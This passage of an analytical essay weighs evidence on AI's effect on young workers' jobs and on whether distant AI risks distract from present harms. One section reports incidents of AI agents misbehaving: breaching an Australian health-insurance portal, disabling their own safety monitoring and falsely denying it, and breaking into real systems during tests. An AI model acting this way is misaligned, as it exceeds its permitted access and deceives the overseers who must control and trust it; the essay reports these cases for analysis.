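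Frank and colleagues found similar timing in claims for unemployment benefits. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release, when an AI effect should have pushed it higher. Once they accounted for interest rates, exposure to AI explained almost none of the remaining change. But people who have never had a job usually can't claim these benefits, so the records leave out many of the people the Stanford group worries about. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from the class of 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap opened before late 2022.

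Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. This is only moderately convincing, because their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. A better reply is that the gap kept widening after interest rates stabilized and began to fall. Tucker estimates that interest rates account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment.

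Over-hiring during the pandemic raises a similar question of timing. Firms hired many people for work that could be done from home, and later cut back. The Stanford group estimates that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 took relative employment in the exposed jobs below its 2018 and 2019 level, which a correction of over-hiring would do only if it went too far.

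Young people's employment in these jobs also fell in recessions before generative AI existed. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, applied today's exposure ratings to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. They measured how much more young people's employment fell than older people's in exposed industries, compared with the same difference in other industries. The result was about 16 percent for the recent period, 15 percent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and 18 percent for 2008–09. The size of the recent fall therefore doesn't prove that AI caused it. But the recent fall came without a recession, and older workers' employment in exposed industries seems to have held up this time, whereas it shrank in the earlier episodes.

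The most plausible explanation is that interest rates and the end of the hiring boom caused much of the early decline, and that AI has contributed since about 2024, though how much is uncertain. In a study reported by Higher Ed Dive, Rodgers and Kassens attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills. They describe an economy in which firms keep their current staff but hire few new people, which is hard on anyone looking for a first job, whatever the cause.

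### Which jobs count as exposed

Nearly all of these studies depend on judgements about which jobs AI could affect. The usual ratings date from 2023, when researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, whether AI could at least halve the time needed for each of thousands of tasks without lowering quality. A task counts fully if a chatbot alone could do this, half if it would need additional software, and not at all otherwise.

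Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, point out that no data can justify giving half weight to tasks that would need new software. Suppose a clerk spends 40 percent of the time on tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up, 40 percent on tasks that would also need software nobody has built, and the rest on tasks that neither could speed up. The clerk's exposure is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. It would be 0.4 if the second group of tasks counted for nothing, and 0.8 if it counted in full. Mouchel and colleagues rated the tasks again with newer models. Whether they found more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings depended on the weight given to the second group.

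Two careful studies can disagree because a different measure of exposure can move an occupation from one group to another. That probably doesn't explain the Stanford result, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures, and all five showed falls of 10 to 13 percent among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The choice of measure matters more for rougher arguments, such as the one in the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees, and infers that AI is probably not the cause, since graduates are much more likely to do exposed work.

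But many people without degrees also do work exposed to AI, such as receptionists and file clerks. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee 2025, since extended to 2026) examines the quarter of occupations where exposure has increased most. The number of workers under 30 in those occupations fell by about 9 percent between early 2023 and early 2026, and by about 15 percent among those without a degree. Rising unemployment among people both with and without degrees is therefore poor evidence that AI isn't a cause.

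### Layoffs, call centers and the spread of AI

*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 US job cuts that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023, only about 1,200 of them in October. The total is small for a country where employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. It may be too high, because some companies name AI rather than admit they hired too many people, or too low, because others may replace staff without announcing it. The count would also miss any company that stopped recruiting graduates instead of laying people off.

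Goldman also estimates that data center construction has added 319,000 jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The smaller number of jobs lost is still a concern, because construction jobs end when the building is finished, and a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician.

The calm in employment records may also depend on the state of the economy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, records from years of growth will understate the layoffs AI has already made possible, and many of those layoffs will come in the next recession.

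Freelancers and call-center workers may feel the effects sooner because their clients can easily stop buying their services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which found that writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release, and that writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 percent.

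*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reports that global call-center employment grew for more than a decade but is now 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call-center workers who leave find other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Yet the industry in the Philippines, one of the largest in the world, added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times's *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). That figure comes from the industry's own association and includes other outsourced office work. Both figures may be right if foreign clients keep moving work to cheaper countries even as each call needs less labor. The Philippine growth is therefore weak evidence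 that chatbots can't replace call-center staff.

AI use still has a lot of room to grow. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Goldman's latest tracker, and more than 60 percent do in computing and publishing (CFi.CN, *高盛AI报告*, 2026, a Chinese news report). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, though only 16 percent did so every day. The 53 percent is higher than the share of businesses partly because large firms employ more people than small ones, and partly because many workers start using AI without waiting for their employer. In Denmark, about 40 percent had used chatbots at workplaces that did nothing to promote them.

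Only one worker in six uses AI daily, so it could hardly have transformed the labor market yet. Both those who fear mass unemployment by mid-century and those who don't should have expected small effects in 2026, so these effects are weak evidence for either view.

### Agents that broke the rules

Companies have also begun to publish cases of AI doing things nobody wanted. Many involve agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June.

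In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The three-month delay is perhaps as worrying as the breach, because the government couldn't respond during that time.

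Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence, with the agent trying too hard to finish its task, but said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

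Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. A sceptic could fairly blame the people who ran the tests, since they had asked for break-ins and misinformed the models about the target, but Anthropic did not accept this as a full excuse.

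An AI system could cause a catastrophe against its developers' wishes only if it acted in ways they did not intend, got past the barriers meant to contain it, and could do enormous damage before anyone stopped it. The cases from 2026 are small, real examples of the first two that engineers can study. In 2015, when Andrew Ng compared evil AI to overpopulation on Mars, the only similar examples were thought experiments and toy problems.

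The third condition does not seem to be met yet. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the claim that October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because the company's training or safeguards would have prevented it. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

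METR's conclusion is reassuring about the models of last summer but much less so about later ones. If limited ability is what keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as models become more capable, unless safeguards improve at least as fast. AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to make their models more capable, so METR's conclusion doesn't show that there is nothing to worry about.

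### From 2026 to 2045

These observations are evidence for the mechanisms people fear. Some employers probably hire fewer beginners because of AI, and some AI systems act against their developers' wishes. It is much harder to infer how large the harm will be in 2045.

The Stanford gap grew by 4 points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that rate, it would grow the remaining 81 points in about 18 and a half years, leaving no young workers in the exposed occupations by January 2045. That date nearly matches Vardi's by coincidence. A slightly different starting month would move it by years, and there is no reason to expect the growth to be steady. The records so far fit steady growth, but they also fit two other outcomes. The gap could shrink before 2030 if it is mostly an aftereffect of high interest rates and over-hiring, or it could widen much faster if AI takes over whole occupations at once,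 in which case older workers would lose their jobs too.

The published incidents are even harder to extrapolate. OpenAI's count of 19 cases can rise because agents have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because the company is looking harder. A company that never looked would have no incidents to publish and might appear the safest. Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction by scaling up the harm from a minor breach, because a catastrophe would require abilities that the agents in these cases apparently lacked.

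## Whether distance lowers concern, and whether distant dangers distract

Some people dismiss a danger in 2045 only because 2045 does not feel real to them. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal level theory to explain reactions like this. It holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. They may think of reading a book next year as broadening their horizons, but of reading it tonight as turning pages. Similarly, they think of losing a job next month as unpaid rent, but of job losses in 2045 as "technological change".

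The theory also holds that distance makes people think about why something is worth doing rather than how hard it will be, which may be why they agree to give a talk next year and regret it the week before. Distance could therefore make voters more willing to accept sacrifices, as long as those also come later. So the theory does not quite imply that an earlier date would make people worry more and demand more of their governments, and only an experiment can show whether a late date lowers concern about AI.

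### Telling people a date

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran such an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace people in a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third, while a control group got no date. The abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that shorter timelines generally increased neither worry about job loss nor support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups, they found that reading a forecast had raised concern about technological unemployment but had not changed policy preferences.

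UC Merced's news account, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that only the 2060 group worried significantly more than the control group. But it also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with that result, so it is safer to rely on the abstract. Even if the 2060 result is right, it does not show that a late date worries people more than an early one, because the 2026 group could have fallen just short of statistical significance. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 members, and a comparison between two of them on a yes-or-no question could be off by 5 or 6 percentage points. Menon and Zhang could therefore easily have missed a small effect of the date, though they probably would have detected a large one.

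Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible. An early date makes the danger seem closer but the forecast harder to believe. Suppose a nurse would find mass job losses in 2026 three times as frightening as in 2060, but thinks them only a fifth as likely. The early forecast then worries her 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times as much as the late one. People who disbelieved the 2026 forecast were right, since the year is nearly over and there have been no mass job losses among nurses. Campaigners who announce a very early date therefore risk losing their audience both when they announce it and when it passes. Someone who thinks an early date is possible could give a range instead, but Menon and Zhang did not test whether that works better.

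The 2060 group matters most for the objection from distance because 2060 was 36 years away in March 2024, slightly further than 2045 was when Vardi wrote his essay. If people naturally disregarded dangers that far off, those who read about 2026 or 2030 should have worried more than the 2060 group, but they generally did not.

### How far off the public thinks the danger is

Most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs by about the date Vardi had in mind. In a late-June survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center asked about the next 20 years, and 71 percent said AI would lead to fewer jobs, 10 percent said it would not make much difference and 5 percent said it would lead to more (*Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Nearly all the rest were unsure. Two years earlier, 64 percent had expected fewer jobs. Among people under 30, the share rose from 61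 to 73 percent, according to Pew's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64*.

The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI barely changed over the same two years, from 51 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026. It had jumped earlier, from 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52 percent the following summer. Perhaps the people who have come to expect fewer jobs were mostly concerned already, or perhaps they expect other people to lose the jobs.

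A Swedish survey allows a more direct test of how common the objection from distance is. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked a random sample of Swedes whether AI would ever bring about various changes, and asked those who said yes when they expected them. The survey ran from June to October 2024 and drew 1,026 replies, a response rate of 25 percent. The table combines the shorter periods into one:

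| Development | Within 20 years | More than 20 years away | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 79% | 4% | 17% |
| A very large rise in unemployment | 39% | 2% | 59% |
| AI that does every job as well as people | 23% | 5% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 23% | 11% | 66% |

Nearly all Swedes either expected mass unemployment within 20 years or said it would never happen. More of them saw uncontrollable superintelligence as a real but distant danger, though six times as many said it would never happen. People who say the danger is too far away to worry about may often mean that it won't happen. Someone who means that needs evidence about what AI can do, and Vardi's reply about the next generation will not persuade them.

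The way the questions were asked probably exaggerates this pattern. Respondents had to say whether something would happen "in the future" before they saw any dates, and someone who thought it was centuries away might reasonably have said no. Some answers are also hard to reconcile, since more people expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34 percent) than expected machines that could do every job as well as people (28 percent).

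American answers about dates are also hard to interpret. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that in 2023 surveys by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit, the median estimate was that AI would have "general intelligence" in two years and reach human level in five. An estimate of general intelligence by 2025 suggests that many respondents had something quite modest in mind. GovAI's *Trend across time* describes an earlier survey in which Americans did not expect disruption of the labor market to increase with time. Public surveys can show how people feel about AI, but they are a poor source of dates, since even AI researchers' answers shift by decades when the wording changes.

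### The charge of distraction

The attention claim is that talk of distant dangers harms people who need help now. Critics pressed it hardest in 2023, after two public appeals. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The short statement on extinction that Vardi signed followed in May.

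Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had earlier written a well-known paper on the harms of language models, answered the March letter within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, citing wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography among other harms. They accused AI companies of using talk of extinction to misdirect regulators, and pointed to the "toothless" voluntary promises executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023.

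The journal Nature joined them that June with an editorial headlined "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as the philosopher Huw Price quotes it in *Big bang, low bar*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarize the editorial's reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. If people believe AI is powerful enough to end the world, nations will race to build it, which brings the companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The same belief lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion about the rules. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued more simply, in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, that institutions have finite attention and people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

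Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) offered what is probably the best argument on this side, and it relies directly on distance. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they put a dilemma to the signatories of the extinction statement. If the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers at once. If they thought such AI was still some way off and required a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, harms already happening should come first. Lazar and colleagues also asked why anyone would trust a society to handle future AI if it would not do the hard work of dealing with the AI it has.

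That last point is a good one, and Lazar and colleagues wanted only to stop extreme risks from dominating the conversation, not to ignore them. But in their dilemma, urgency depends on when the harm arrives. By Russell's reasoning, it depends just as much on how long a solution takes, so a danger 20 years away can be as urgent as one already here. The dilemma has also weakened since 2023, because many forecasters now expect very powerful AI within a few years, and some of them do call for a halt.

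Much of this dispute does not apply to Vardi, whose main worry was work. The critics count harm to workers among the present harms that deserve more attention. The charge of distraction applies to warnings about extinction, which he considers very unlikely.

### What headlines about extinction do to other worries

If talk of distant dangers distracts from present ones, reading about extinction should make people less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing.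 Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed the ratings:

| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
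|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If talk of distant risks distracted people from present ones, the ratings in the last three rows should have fallen, but five of the six rose. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, only the two figures for existential harm and the rise of 0.18 were statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in May just missed significance and did not recur in the larger experiment in June. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its evidence. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that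 talk of distant risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

People in every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones. They also considered the immediate harms more likely, and job losses were among the harms that worried them most. The likelihood ratings are slightly biased against existential risk because the question covered only the next ten years, so someone who feared a catastrophe in 2045 would have had to give it a low rating. But the question about capability had no time limit, and people still rated immediate harms higher.

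Surprisingly, people on average expected existential harms to have about as large an impact as immediate ones, even though existential harms include human extinction and immediate harms include misinformation. This may be partly because the scale stops at 10, so someone who rates misinformation an 8 can rate extinction only two points higher.

### What opinion surveys cannot show about money and laws

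Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and a participant could give every harm a 10. But legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money, so warnings about extinction could take both from work on present harms even if no member of the public worried any less about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Participants also read only five short items, once, and years of alarming coverage might affect people differently.

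Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs of distraction in what companies and governments do and found the charge largely unsupported. In 2024, for example, the governor of California signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Swoboda and colleagues also think ChatGPT explains both the talk of extinction and the investment in AI more simply than the claim that the talk drives the investment. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru and colleagues attacked, so a sceptical reader may want to check the examples. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased and abusive material from training data, for instance, may be a priority for someone worried about current AI but nearly useless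 for preventing extinction.

Other events point both ways. At the international summit on AI safety that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. But in August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $0.57 million over five years in 2021. Interest in AI in general was growing after ChatGPT, though, and the grant might have been even larger if nobody had mentioned extinction. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar legislatures or foundations that had heard more or less about extinction risk, and nobody seems to have done so.

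Shulman and Thornley estimated that the world was spending less than 100 million dollars a year on catastrophic AI risk when they wrote. Even if all of that money would otherwise have gone to fighting present harms, which is very unlikely, work on those harms could have lost no more than that amount. The same month as the summit, ten American philanthropies announced more than 200 million dollars for work on AI's present harms, though they did not say over how many years. Direct competition for money was therefore probably a small problem at the time. Competition for senior officials' time could have mattered more, but it is much harder to measure.

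Some measures address both present and future harms. Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction. An inspector needs access to a company's systems to check whether a model discriminates against job applicants, and needs the same access to check whether it will switch off its own monitoring. This year's incidents make present and future harms harder to separate. The agent that broke into an Australian health insurance portal in June did a small harm and gave some warning of larger ones.

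### Jobs, children and extinction

Making people choose is a better way to study competition for attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,063 Americans in October 2025, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest overall, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

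Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the low score. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can become, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. None of these is distance in time, but the last is close to construal level theory, since an event without any personal reference point is bound to be abstract.

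The four researchers work in advocacy and policy, and they say openly that they want to mobilize the public to demand regulation. They also take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. A greater weakness is that three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to the middle of the scale. Better-written messages might raise extinction's score as much. Trippenbach and colleagues mention *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion and policy, though they think it succeeded because many viewers remembered the Second World War.

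The messages about children seem to have moved people because of present dangers, so the result supports Vardi's appeal to the next generation less than it may appear to. Focus group participants kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The respondents' ages are better evidence for Vardi. People over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs, even though few of them will look for work again. Apparently many people do care about their children's working lives, as Vardi assumed.

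People who are moved by a message often do not act on it. In the focus groups, people who worried about their jobs seldom thought of politics as the answer, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. This may help explain why Menon and Zhang raised concern about unemployment but not support for any policy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, measured the gap between intention and action among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Nearly 43 percent said they would sign an online petition about AI and automation, but about 3 percent did, roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would.

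Battiston and colleagues also had some participants read an invented political statement about these technologies. A pessimistic statement predicting fewer jobs and worse working conditions raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. Describing what would happen to workers changed people's views about policy, whereas the dates in Menon and Zhang's experiment had not. The comparison is rough because the questions differed between the two experiments, but it suggests that campaigners have more to gain from describing the harm than from arguing about the year.

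Campaigners have good reason to study these results, but the results are not evidence about how likely a catastrophe is or how bad it would be. Someone who can't bear to think about cancer still has a reason to see a doctor about a lump, and extinction would be no more likely if headlines about it had terrified everyone. The public has some authority over which harms matter most and what sacrifices are acceptable, since it will bear both, but it has no such authority on whether an AI system can escape its developers' control.

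Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. That could happen if the rules give inspectors access to the most advanced models. But voters worried about teenagers and chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit, which would do nothing about a model that can break out of a test environment. Nearer concerns would then distract from the larger risks, the reverse of what Nature's editors feared.
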